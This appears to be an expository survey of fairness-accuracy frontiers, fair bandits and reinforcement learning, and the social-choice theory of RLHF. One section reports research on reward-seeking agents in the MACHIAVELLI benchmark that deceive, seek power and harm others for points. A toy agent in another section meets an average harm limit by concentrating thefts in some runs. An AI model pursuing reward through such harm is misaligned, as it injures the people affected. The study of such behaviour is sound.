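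Liang and colleagues checked two medical datasets. In the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied, they predicted which patients would have more than six chronic illnesses. The rule that was best for Black patients misclassified about 4.2 per cent of Black patients and 1.9 per cent of White patients. The rule that was best for White patients misclassified about 4.9 and 1.8 per cent, respectively. These inputs are skewed, so the main way to shrink the gap is to make predictions worse for both groups. Part of the gap arises because severe illness is more common among Black patients. Predicting that nobody would be so ill gives errors of about 6 per cent for Black patients and 2 per cent for White patients. The other dataset contained 101,766 records of diabetes patients and was used to predict who would return to hospital. The errors for men and women were almost identical,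 at about 39 per cent, so making them equal would barely reduce accuracy.

### Whether to hide group membership

The people who care about fairness often do not choose the algorithm. A regulator may control which data a hospital can use, while the hospital picks the most accurate rule those data allow. The regulator can ban an input, round it, or add random noise to it.

With the protein test, a hospital that knows each patient's group can use both cutoffs and reach errors of (0.15, 0.12). A regulator who wants no gap can add noise to Blue's results until both groups have an error of 0.15. If the regulator banned group identity instead, both errors would be 0.19, so the ban makes a designer worse off whatever weight they put on fairness. Liang and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the other inputs are strictly balanced, meaning that each group has a strictly lower error than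 the other under its own best rule. The proof assumes that the hospital would rather use either group's best rule than have no data.

With the blood test, the same ban makes no difference to a designer who only wants to minimise total errors, because one rule is best for both groups. A designer who wants equality would still benefit from using group identity, because adding noise to Blue's results alone would give errors of (0.30, 0.30). Under the ban, the noise would raise Red's error as well.

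If group identity is available, banning any other input that would change some decisions in both groups also makes every designer worse off. If group identity isn't available, a ban may be the best option for a regulator who cares a lot about the gap. Banning the blood test, for example, would lead the hospital to treat nobody. Liang and colleagues apply this to American universities, which can no longer consider race in admissions. Universities that care enough about equality may now have a reason to ignore test scores too, since the scores predict college grades better for some groups than for others.

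### When the best rule refuses those who would benefit most

A cutoff rule usually accepts everyone above the cutoff. Wilms and Heitz show that some fairness measures instead lead to a rule that accepts everyone *below* a cutoff in one of the groups, and so favours people with a lower chance of success.

In their example, a patient gains 1 from treatment if sick and loses 1 if healthy, so a patient who is sick with probability p gains 2p − 1 on average. The clinic gains 1 for treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 for treating a healthy one, for an average of 1.5p − 0.5, so it wants to treat anyone whose p is above one third.

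Suppose there are ten patients in each group. Red has two patients at p = 0.9 and eight at 0.6, and Blue has eight at 0.6 and two at 0.1. The clinic treats everyone except the two at 0.1. Red's patients gain 2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2 = 3.2 in total and Blue's gain 1.6, which is the most that Blue's patients could gain. If a regulator requires equal average benefit, the clinic has to remove 1.6 from Red, and it can do so in two ways:

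| Whom the clinic refuses in Red | Benefit lost by patients | Payoff lost by the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The two patients at 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| The eight patients at 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The clinic does better by refusing the two patients who most need treatment, because each refusal removes so much benefit that two are enough. Demographic parity doesn't create this incentive because it counts every treatment equally, so the clinic would refuse the patients with the lowest p, who are worth least to the clinic.

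In a simulation with these payoffs, Wilms and Heitz found that the reversed rule was best under all but the most lenient limits on the gap. The problem can arise only when the decision helps some people and harms others on average. Even then, it does not arise for the bank in the lending example, which is stricter than its applicants would be for themselves. A designer can avoid the problem by aiming to raise the worse-off group's benefit instead of equalising the two groups' benefits, since refusing Red's sickest patients does nothing for Blue. The designer can also forbid the algorithm from refusing anyone while accepting a member of the same group who would benefit less.

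### Estimating the frontier from limited data

All the frontiers so far assume that the designer knows the true chances. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study a designer who has to estimate one linear model for two groups from a limited sample. American lenders are often in this position, because people commonly read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as forbidding separate models.

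Estimation can redistribute errors between groups even when it hardly changes the average. Suppose the outcome equals some feature in Red and twice that feature in Blue, but a shared model has to use a single multiple, m, for both groups. In suitable units, this adds an error of (m − 1)² in Red and (m − 2)² in Blue. A designer who weights the groups equally wants m = 1.5, which adds 0.25 to each. If an unlucky sample gives m = 1.6, the added errors become 0.36 in Red and 0.16 in Blue. The average rises by only 0.01, but Red is 0.11 worse off and Blue is 0.09 better off. A developer who monitored only the average would conclude that the model was close to its target.

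The best way to collect data depends on what the designer already knows. A lender may know the characteristics of its whole applicant pool but have repayment records for only a few borrowers. Fallah and colleagues show that this lender should collect more records from the group that has more weight in its objective, noisier outcomes or more varied characteristics. A lender that doesn't know the applicant pool, and whose groups differ greatly in what predicts default, should collect similar numbers of records from each group. Fallah and colleagues also bound the error along the whole frontier at once, and the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of cases in each group.

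### Outcomes that nobody recorded

More data of the same kind will not help if the records leave out the people the current system refuses. In the lending example, the bank approves 40 people in B, of whom about 5 default. Anyone among the 60 it refused who would have repaid also counts as an error, but the bank cannot know how many there are, so B's error rate could be anywhere between 5 and 65 per cent. By the same reasoning, A's is between 6.5 and 36.5 per cent. The true rates are about 47 per cent in B and 27.5 per cent in A, but the bank cannot tell from its own records which group it judges less accurately.

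Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show what a designer can still learn when some outcomes are missing. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and unfairness by the gap in approval rates between the two groups, and check every pattern of missing outcomes consistent with the records. If the current algorithm is off the frontier under every such pattern, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups without widening the gap, whatever the missing outcomes are.

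If the current algorithm passes that check, the designer needs stronger assumptions to locate the frontier. One is that the recorded features capture everything that affected both who got approved and who would repay. Another is that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. The designer can then give more weight to approved people who resemble those the system usually refuses. A bank with a strict cutoff violates the second assumption because nobody below the cutoff gets a loan, so it would first have to lend to a few of those applicants at random. Liu, Molinari and Velez are still working on applications to real data.

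### How large the cost is in practice

The most encouraging evidence comes from public services. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied systems that choose who gets limited help. An earlier project of theirs had found that fairness reduced accuracy only a little in a system that chose people in Los Angeles for social services meant to keep them out of jail. The new study found that the loss of accuracy remained negligible across several other policy areas, over time, and for different budgets and sizes of the protected group.

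Studies of lending and detention have found larger losses from fairness requirements. Equal opportunity cost the lender in Hardt and colleagues' study about 7 per cent of its maximum profit and demographic parity 30 per cent, while Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that equal detention rates would increase violent crime by 9 per cent. These results don't contradict Rodolfa and colleagues' findings, because they concern different requirements and payoffs. An agency with a fixed number of places only swaps some recipients for others with similar scores, whereas a lender under demographic parity may have to move its cutoffs a long way.

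Recent work supports the idea that accuracy suffers little until fairness requirements become strict, when it can fall substantially. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) gradually increased the weight on fairness on four standard datasets. Accuracy stayed fairly stable at small and moderate weights, then fell noticeably at high ones. The lending arithmetic predicts this pattern when applicants' chances of repaying are spread out, because a fairness requirement first affects the applicants whom the lender was almost equally willing to approve or reject. The loss of accuracy also depended on how unfair the model was without a fairness requirement, and the results were erratic on the smallest dataset, which had only 1,000 people.

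*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) gives reasons to distrust any single figure for the benefit. On a dataset about students, a constraint on error rates cut one model's gap in error rates by 64 per cent, but a constraint on favourable predictions cut its gap in those predictions by only 9 per cent. On a medical dataset, the corresponding reductions for another model were 12 and 81 per cent. On loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, the ratio between income groups in predicted defaults improved from 2.78 to 0.97, where 1 is parity. This would look like a success if only the ratio were reported, but the model achieved it by predicting default for about 40 per cent of borrowers at every income level.

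Fairness and accuracy can sometimes improve together. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites projects that improved both by collecting more data or correcting biases in the data they had. According to the paper, a trade-off is unavoidable in theory if the most accurate model has larger errors for one group and nobody can reduce them. But developers often can reduce them, so they should try before assuming a trade-off.

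### Gaining on both counts

A frontier describes the best rules that the inputs allow, and many real systems fall short of it. Their developers may have stopped training too early, tried only one type of model or predicted a poor substitute for the real aim. Correcting any of these can raise both the payoff and fairness.

Wilms and Heitz tested a published training method for fair classifiers on the Adult census data. Even when trained only for accuracy, the method was less accurate than a simple cutoff, because it accepted some people below the best cutoff and refused some above it. When they asked for smaller gaps between the two groups, it applied a different cutoff to each, though it had no access to anyone's group. Part of the accuracy that seemed to be lost to fairness was therefore lost to poor engineering, and a court that objects to separate cutoffs might object to this method too.

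Equally accurate models can also treat groups differently. Two models that each misclassify 100 of 1,000 applicants may misclassify different people, with 70 of the errors in group B under one model and 50 under the other. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*. A firm that trains only one model cannot know whether an equally accurate but fairer one was available.

This matters in American discrimination law. If a hiring or lending practice disproportionately harms a protected group, the firm can defend it as a business necessity. The challenger can still win by showing that a *less discriminatory alternative* would serve the same purpose. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) notes that in some cases courts have expected the firm itself to search reasonably for one. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) reports that several federal and state regulators had also told firms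 to search while developing their algorithms. Regulators can withdraw such statements more easily than legislators can repeal a statute.

Firms worry that the search might never end, since another attempt could always turn up a fairer model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a way to establish that a firm has searched enough, based on how much further searching is likely to achieve. Returns diminish because, if a firm retrains the same kind of model a hundred times with different random starting points, the last attempt has only a 1 in 100 chance of being the fairest so far. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends also comparing different families of models, using mortgage lending as an example. A firm that follows either approach should test the chosen model on new cases, because the fairest of a hundred models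 on one sample probably ranks first partly by luck.

*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) gives challengers a more direct way to use the frontier, a statistical test of whether an algorithm's group errors lie on it. If they don't, some other algorithm is at least as good for both groups and at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. The test requires outcomes for everyone, so the later work on missing outcomes matters for lenders.

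The choice of frontier also affects the legal argument. Wilms and Heitz allow separate cutoffs for each group, so a bank could fall short of their frontier even if no lawful rule would do better. To show that the bank has a real alternative, a challenger would need to compare the bank's current rule with others it may legally use.

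## Decisions learned over time

When a bank lends to a few applicants below its cutoff to find out whether they would repay, the ones who default are left worse off. People can also be harmed when a hospital tests a drug or a website tests a new ranking. The designer of any system that learns by trying things out has to decide who bears this risk.

### Trying out treatments on a line of patients

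The simplest model of learning by trial is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. In each of T rounds, an algorithm picks one of k options, called arms, and receives a random reward whose average is unknown in advance. In a drug trial, each round is a new patient, each arm is a drug, and the reward is how well the drug works. The algorithm has to *explore* by trying drugs it has little data on, and *exploit* by giving patients the drug that has done best so far.

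Researchers usually score such an algorithm by its average regret, which is the mean reward of the best arm less the average of the expected rewards that successive patients receive. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, object that an algorithm can do well on this measure while testing drugs carelessly on the first few patients, because the many later patients outweigh them. They replace the average with the geometric mean, which is Nash welfare applied to the patients:

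Nash regret = mean of the best arm − (m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T)^(1/T)

Here m_t is the expected reward of patient t before anyone knows which drug the algorithm will pick.

Suppose one drug cures 80 per cent of patients and another cures 20 per cent. A hospital uses the first 20 of its 100 patients to find out which is better, then gives that drug to the other 80.

| How the first 20 patients get their drugs | Average regret | Nash regret | Nash regret on the actual run |
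|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss for each patient | 0.060 | 0.072 | 0.103 |
| The first ten get the weaker drug, the next ten the stronger | 0.060 | 0.104 | 0.104 |

Both methods give about ten people the weaker drug, so their average regret is the same. The coin toss has lower Nash regret because it gives each of the 20 patients an even chance of the better drug, whereas ten patients in the second row have no chance of it.

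UCB (upper confidence bound), the standard bandit algorithm, can fail badly by this measure. It scores each arm by its average result so far plus a bonus for arms with few trials, and picks the arm with the highest score. In an example from Barman and colleagues, one arm always gives a reward of 1 and another almost never gives any reward. UCB then tries the arms in a nearly fixed order, so certain patients are almost sure to get the second arm. A single such patient reduces the geometric mean by about 82%.

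Their own algorithm therefore starts by choosing arms at random, which gives every early patient at least a 1 in k chance of the best drug, and later switches to a rule like UCB. Its Nash regret is at most a constant times √(k log T / T). No algorithm can guarantee average regret that shrinks faster than √(k/T), and Nash regret is never smaller than average regret, so this is close to the best possible rate, and protecting early patients adds little regret in the long run.

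However, the long run can be very long, because the random phase in the simplest version of the algorithm lasts for 16√(kT log T / log k) rounds. With two drugs, that is about 8,250 of 10,000 patients, or about 100,000 of a million. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Ray Chowdhury, 2025) instead ends the random phase once one arm's results are good enough, and then runs ordinary UCB. Its method also allows for treatments that harm some patients, as long as none is harmful on average. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) extends this work to problems in which a result for one option also gives information about others.

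The last column of the table comes from an objection to the whole approach. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (Ghosh, 2026) points out that a trial happens only once and treats each patient only once, so an average over imaginary repetitions doesn't describe what happened to them. Ghosh instead takes the geometric mean of the expected rewards of the arms that patients actually got, and averages over runs afterwards. By that measure, the coin toss has almost no advantage, since about ten people still get the weaker drug. Ghosh proves that regret can shrink at the same rate as before, apart from logarithmic factors, but only if every arm has a mean above zero, because if one patient gets a drug that never works, the welfare of the entire run is zero, however many others recover.

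That seems too harsh for a drug trial, where somebody has to try the drug before anyone can know it doesn't work. The original measure counts a fair chance as a benefit to patients, which is roughly what a volunteer in a randomised trial agrees to. Ghosh's version makes more sense where people have not agreed to a lottery and care only about what they received.

In the one-parameter family of welfare functions, Nash welfare has an inequality aversion of α = 1, and a higher α protects the unluckiest patients more strongly. Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, prove that the best achievable regret keeps the usual rate, up to logarithmic factors, until α reaches 2. Above that, it scales as √(k^(α−1)/T). With ten drugs and α = 4, the hospital would need about 100 times as many patients as under Nash welfare for a comparable guarantee. Earlier methods had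 higher regret partly because they tried all drugs equally often. The new algorithm first looks for any drug that clearly does some good, then pairs risky trials of other drugs with use of that one, so that no patient's prospects fall too low.

### When one group does the exploring

Patients also differ in how much they stand to lose from a trial. In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek and Farias (2021) consider two groups that can both try a new treatment, while each has its own established treatment. Suppose the average benefit is 0.4 for the new treatment, 0.5 for group A's established treatment and 0.7 for group B's. A patient who tries the new treatment then loses 0.1 on average in group A and 0.3 in group B. Trying it only on A is therefore the way to learn that it is worse with the smallest total loss.

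Baek and Farias prove that every algorithm with the lowest possible total regret does this in the long run. The group with the worst alternatives does no better by sharing data than by running a trial by itself. A version of UCB produces this outcome without anyone intending it. Its bonus for uncertainty occasionally lifts the new treatment's score above 0.5, and A then tries it. Each try shrinks the bonus, so the score hardly ever reaches 0.7 and B almost never has to try the treatment.

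As an alternative, they maximise the product of the two groups' savings relative to separate trials. Their formulas give these long-run figures for the example, each to be multiplied by the logarithm of the number of rounds:

| Arrangement | A's regret | B's regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trials | 20 | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| Lowest total regret | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Largest product of savings | 18.9 | 3.3 | 22.2 |

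B now carries out about 6 per cent of the trials. Its regret is half what it would be alone, and A's is slightly lower too. Total regret is 11 per cent above the minimum. Baek and Farias also tested the idea on records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can vary tenfold between people. Sharing the burden across races and age groups increased total regret only slightly.

Defending the lowest-regret arrangement on the grounds that A is no worse off than without B assumes that sharing data never hurts a group. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) examines how a majority's presence can raise a minority's regret. Baek and Farias call its example somewhat pathological, since the harm disappears as the number of rounds grows. But real trials have a limited number of rounds, so a hospital should still compare each group's results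 with what that group could have expected alone.

### One server and two users

At a traffic light, letting one road through lengthens the queue on another, so each choice changes the situation for the next, unlike in a bandit problem. Researchers describe such a problem as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system is in some state, such as the length of each queue. The algorithm takes an action and receives a reward, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. *Reinforcement learning* means learning a decision rule for such a process by trial and error. The rule's *return* is the total reward it collects over a run, often with later rewards counted for less.

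When a system serves several people, each of them has a separate return, and the designer needs a welfare function to combine them. Suppose a server can handle one request per round, two users always have a request waiting, and a user gains 1 each time the server picks them. After ten rounds the returns always add up to 10, so the utilitarian sum can't distinguish between any of these rules. Nash welfare, taken here as the geometric mean, can be computed in two ways:

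| Rule | Returns | Nash welfare of the expected returns | Expected Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve the first user | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| Toss a coin once and serve the winner throughout | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 5 | 0 |
| Toss a coin every round | Varies | 5 | 4.72 |

If a single coin toss at the start decides which of two users gets everything, each user expects a return of 5, so the Nash welfare of the expected returns is 5. But one user always ends up with nothing, so the Nash welfare of every run is 0, and so is the expected welfare, which averages over runs. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) prefer expected welfare because they do not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every run and evens out only across many.

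If the same two users come back every day and the server tosses a new coin each morning, their totals will even out over a year, and the welfare of expected returns describes their situation reasonably well. That measure is also better when there is only one item to allocate, such as a donated kidney. Any allocation then leaves someone with nothing, so expected Nash welfare is 0 for both a fair lottery and favouritism. In most other cases where people experience one run, such as a patient's course of treatment, expected welfare is closer to what they care about.

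The choice also determines what information the rule needs. Alternating requires a record of who was served last, or at least of the round number. Without that information, a rule can only choose at random with fixed probabilities, which achieves at best the 4.72 in the last row. Fan, Peng and colleagues give an example with a much wider gap. One of n users, picked at random, receives 1, and the system then chooses one user to leave out while everyone else receives 1. If the system has a record of who received 1 first, it can leave out that user, for a Nash welfare of 1. Without a record, it leaves out the right user only one time in n. Otherwise someone has nothing and the Nash welfare is 0, so with ten users the expected Nash welfare is 0.1.

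### Learning to be fair to several users

The welfare of expected returns is easier to optimise. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, study it with the generalised Gini function, which gives the most weight to whoever is worst off. They prove that there is always an optimal rule that needs no memory, though it may have to choose at random, as the server does when it tosses a coin every round. If later rewards count for less, the best rule depends on the starting state, and a plan that was optimal at the start may no longer look optimal halfway through. A designer who kept re-optimising would then abandon the plan, and standard methods that work backwards from the final step do not apply directly.

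Siddique and colleagues adapted three common learning algorithms and tested them in simulations of a nature reserve, a road junction and a data centre. In the reserve, the algorithms had to balance sea otters against the abalone they eat. The adapted algorithms raised Gini welfare and reduced inequality in all three settings, but lowered average performance in the reserve and at the junction. In an earlier experiment, Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, compared a standard traffic controller with one trained on the Gini function at an eight-lane junction. The Gini controller increased the average wait by only 1.5 per cent, from 420.72 to 427.05 time steps, and made waits much more equal across lanes.

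Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue for Nash welfare instead. They set out four conditions for ranking policies by people's expected returns:

- If one policy is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it ranks higher.
- Only the ratios between a person's returns under two policies matter, so a doubling counts the same whether it starts from 1 or from 50.
- The ranking does not depend on people's names.
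- Between a better and a worse policy there is always some blend of the two that matches any policy ranked between them.

If every state offers at least four actions, any measure that meets all four conditions must rank policies as Nash welfare does. Maximin fails the first two conditions, and the Gini function fails the second. The result depends mainly on the second condition, which suits a designer who can't compare one person's units with another's but discards information that a designer who can compare them would want to use. For example, an aid agency that knows who is hungry has no reason to treat every doubling of income as equally valuable.

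Mandal and Gan also show that regret under Nash welfare must grow exponentially with the number of people, at least in proportion to n(H/2)^n × √(SAT), for n people, S states, A actions and T runs of H steps each. Under maximin or the Gini function, it need not grow with n. This is a weaker practical argument against Nash welfare than it seems, because the growth is partly a matter of units. Mandal and Gan use the product of people's returns without taking the nth root, and with ten people and ten steps that product can reach ten billion. Dividing their lower bound by the largest possible product, H^n, leaves n/2^n × √(SAT), which shrinks as more people join. The result therefore doesn't show that Nash welfare is harder to learn when regret is measured relative to the largest possible product.

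Expected welfare is harder to maximize. Fan, Peng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare, even when nothing is random and the designer knows exactly how the system works. Their proof uses a system that hands out items one at a time. Finding the best policy for this system is the same problem as finding the best way to divide indivisible goods, which was already known to be this hard.

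They therefore settle for an approximate method that changes Q-learning, the table-based method from the pricing simulations, in two ways. Each entry in the table holds a list of future returns, one for each user, instead of a single number. The system also keeps a running total of what each user has received, and picks the action for which

welfare of (returns so far + estimated future returns)

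is highest. In the server example, suppose the users have received 5 and 4 with one round to go. Serving the first would give (6, 4), with a Nash welfare of 4.90, and serving the second would give (5, 5), with a Nash welfare of 5, so the server picks the second. The table settles down to stable values as learning continues, but nothing guarantees that the resulting decisions are the best ones.

Fan, Peng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi serving several routes and on an agent collecting gold, gems and swords. It had the highest Nash welfare in both. A weighted sum did worst in the taxi simulation because the taxi neglected some routes under every set of weights they tried. When they raised the value of swords to correct a similar neglect, the weighted-sum agent switched to swords and ignored gems, while the Nash agent's behaviour hardly changed. Both simulations were small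 grid worlds, and learning slowed as the number of users grew, so a delivery company with thousands of customers could not use the table directly.

### Limits on an agent that seeks reward

These methods all put people's interests into the reward. A designer can instead leave the reward unchanged and limit the harm an agent may do in pursuing it. This approach to value alignment is useful when people can agree more easily on what the agent must not do than on everything they want from it. The standard model is a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which each action has a cost as well as a reward. The agent seeks the highest expected return among the policies whose expected total cost stays within a set limit (*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, 2025).

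Many algorithms solve this with an adjustable penalty, like the one a lender can use to meet a welfare floor. The agent trains on reward minus λ × cost. In the classical form, set out in *CSPO* (2026), λ changes after each training round by a step size times the gap between the expected cost and d.

Suppose an agent plays a game with ten scenes. In each scene it can act honestly for 2 points or steal for 5, and the developer allows an average of three thefts per game. With no penalty, the agent steals ten times and scores 50. A theft earns 3 extra points, so the agent stops stealing once the penalty per theft, λ, exceeds 3. With a step size of 0.4, λ rises from 0 to 2.8 and then to 5.6, and the agent stops stealing. λ then falls by 1.2 per game until it drops below 3, when the agent starts stealing again. Over many games, the agent steals in every scene of three games out of ten and in no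 scene of the rest.

The average is exactly three thefts and 29 points, so the agent meets its limit, though no single game has three thefts. This is the same problem as the server's coin toss, but with harm instead of service. A limit on expected cost does not control how the harm is spread across runs, and the other seven games do nothing to reduce the harm to people in the three bad ones. To keep every game to at most three thefts, the agent would have to count its thefts, and the developer would have to forbid a fourth.

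### Points and harm in MACHIAVELLI

A constraint also needs a measure of harm, and for most real tasks nobody has recorded one. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to supply one. It introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based adventure games with more than half a million scenes. An agent reads a scene, picks one of the listed choices and earns points for in-game achievements. Language models labelled the scenes for deception, injury, power-seeking and other kinds of harm, so researchers can score an agent's conduct separately from its points.

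Pan and colleagues found that agents trained only for points tended to behave worse, but that steering them towards less harmful choices could improve their conduct while they still played competently. The labels describe harm to fictional characters, and an agent might treat a game differently from a real task. The benchmark is useful for comparing agents on identical scenes.

Later work found a similar pattern in agents built from language models. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), the basic agent scored the most points, committed the most ethical violations and used the most power. Adding an instruction to behave well reduced the violations and left the points about the same. The effect was modest, with violation scores ranging from 103.6 for the basic agent to 97.0 for the lowest-scoring version. The agents used Llama 2 7B, which is far weaker than current models, so the size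 of the effect may not carry over to them.

If an instruction can reduce harm without lowering an agent's score, some of the harm was not earning points, and a developer can remove it without choosing a trade-off weight. The harder cases are those where acting well means giving up points. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested some of the best language models of the time in two repeated games, the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which a player can gain by letting others down. It set the games in stories that made the moral stakes explicit, but the models still often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so would have reduced their payoff. To prevent harm that benefits the agent, a developer needs a penalty or a limit strong enough to outweigh the agent's gain.

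## Training language models on the preferences of people who disagree

Nobody has a formula for scoring a chatbot's answer to a question about grief or tax law, so developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model on their choices. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it the foundational technique of current alignment work and says all the leading labs use it. People often disagree about which answer is better, but the developer still produces a single model.

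### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts from a model that has already learned from a large body of text and from sample answers. It then has three steps:

1. *Collect comparisons.* People read a prompt and two answers, and pick the one they prefer.
2. *Fit a reward model.* A second model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices.
3. *Train the language model.* It learns to write answers with high scores, and pays a penalty for moving away from the original model.

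The second step usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that

P(people prefer answer y to answer z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Two answers with equal rewards should each win half the time. If one answer's reward is 1 higher, it should win 73 per cent of comparisons, and if it is 3 higher, 95 per cent. To fit the rewards, the developer minimises the sum of log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))) over all comparisons. A comparison adds 0.31 to this sum if the winner's reward is 1 higher than the loser's, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower. Adding 10 to every reward would change neither the predictions nor the sum, because both depend only on the differences between rewards.

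In the third step, the language model maximises

average reward − c × KL(new model, original model)

The last term, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of ln(new probability ÷ original probability) over the answers the new model writes. The reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answer, so without this penalty the language model could drift into odd text that happens to score well. If training finds the best solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/c). With c = 0.1, a reward gap of only 0.3 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other by about 20. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that small errors in the rewards can therefore cause large differences in what the model writes.

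Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In the theory below, DPO and RLHF have the same solution, so the results apply to both.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around one true reward. When people want different things, fitting the model amounts to applying a voting rule close to one that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. An answer's *Borda score* is the share of comparisons it wins against an answer drawn at random from the comparison data. With enough data, and a reward model flexible enough to give every answer its own reward, the learned rewards rank answers in the same order as their Borda scores.

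At the best fit, changing one answer's reward cannot reduce the loss, so the share of wins the model predicts for each answer must equal its actual share. Since the predicted share rises with the answer's reward, the answer that wins more often of any two must have the higher reward.

Borda's rule favours answers that nearly everybody finds acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. Developers sometimes want this, though critics of the rule complain that it rewards blandness. The ranking also depends on which other answers are in the sample. Suppose answer x beats both y and z in 60 per cent of comparisons, and y beats z in 70 per cent. Then x averages 60 per cent and y averages 55, so x has the higher reward. If two paraphrases of z are added, x still averages 60 but y rises to 62.5, so y now has the higher reward even though nobody's preferences have changed. Language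 models produce paraphrases frequently. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, but somebody has to decide what counts as close.

In practice, reward models also have to score answers that nobody has compared, using features that answers share. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model, if its flexibility is limited, can rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers, because fitting the other comparisons reduces the total loss more.

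### When the less useful answer wins

Suppose a chatbot can explain a diagnosis in technical terms (answer a) or in plain language (answer b). Sixty per cent of users are comfortable with either, and rate a at 0.6 and b at 0.5. The other 40 per cent can't follow the technical version, and rate a at 0 and b at 1. Average utility is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36 for a, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70 for b.

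The answer RLHF favours depends on how reliably people choose the answer they like better. Suppose each user chooses b over a with probability σ(β × (their utility for b − their utility for a)). Choices are noisy when β is low, and even slight preferences nearly always decide them when β is high.

| β | First group picks b | Second group picks b | b wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 73.1% | 57.7% |
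| 16.1 | 16.7% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 20 | 11.9% | 100% | 47.2% |

At β = 1, the noise in people's choices helps the win rate reflect how strongly each side feels, because people who barely care choose almost at random while people who care a lot choose fairly consistently. At β = 20, people with a slight preference choose almost as consistently as people with an overwhelming one, so the larger group prevails and option a wins about 53 per cent of comparisons.

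Training then magnifies this narrow margin. The reward gap is ln(0.528/0.472), or about 0.11. If the original model wrote each answer half the time and c is 0.05, the trained model writes answer a about 91 per cent of the time. Average utility falls from 0.53 to 0.39, so the training leaves users worse off overall.

More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the developer would see the same data if every user rated a 0.006 higher than b. In that population, a would also win about 53 per cent of comparisons at β = 20, and it really would be the better answer.

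### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define the *distortion* of a training method as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the population where this ratio is largest. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses by a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities and the same β. In the diagnosis example, always writing *a* gives a ratio of 0.70/0.36 = 1.94, but the ratio can be larger in other populations.

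They compare RLHF with *Nash learning from human feedback*, which has no reward model. It treats training as a game between two language models, which a model wins by writing the answer that people prefer. The solution is a model whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other model the developer allows. If people prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, which can happen in a group even when each member's preferences are consistent, the trained model gives each of the three answers some of the time. If one answer beats every other, and the developer doesn't limit how far the model can move from the original, the trained model always gives that answer.

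| Method | No limit on leaving the original model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about β and a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without bound |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

The exact upper limit on Nash learning's distortion is (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is 1.08 at β = 1 and 10 at β = 20. Gölz and colleagues suggest 4.6 as a plausible β, because someone comparing the best possible answer with the worst would then pick the worst answer 1 per cent of the time. At that β, Nash learning's distortion is at most 2.34, so it delivers at least 43 per cent of the best average utility. RLHF's upper limit without a constraint is the square of the same formula, or 5.5.

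The proof replaces the curve σ with straight lines. Near zero the curve has a slope of 1/4, and the line from its midpoint to its value at β has a smaller slope, ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. For any two models N and S, these slopes give

N's win rate against S − 1/2 ≤ β × (average utility of N ÷ 4 − ℓ × average utility of S)

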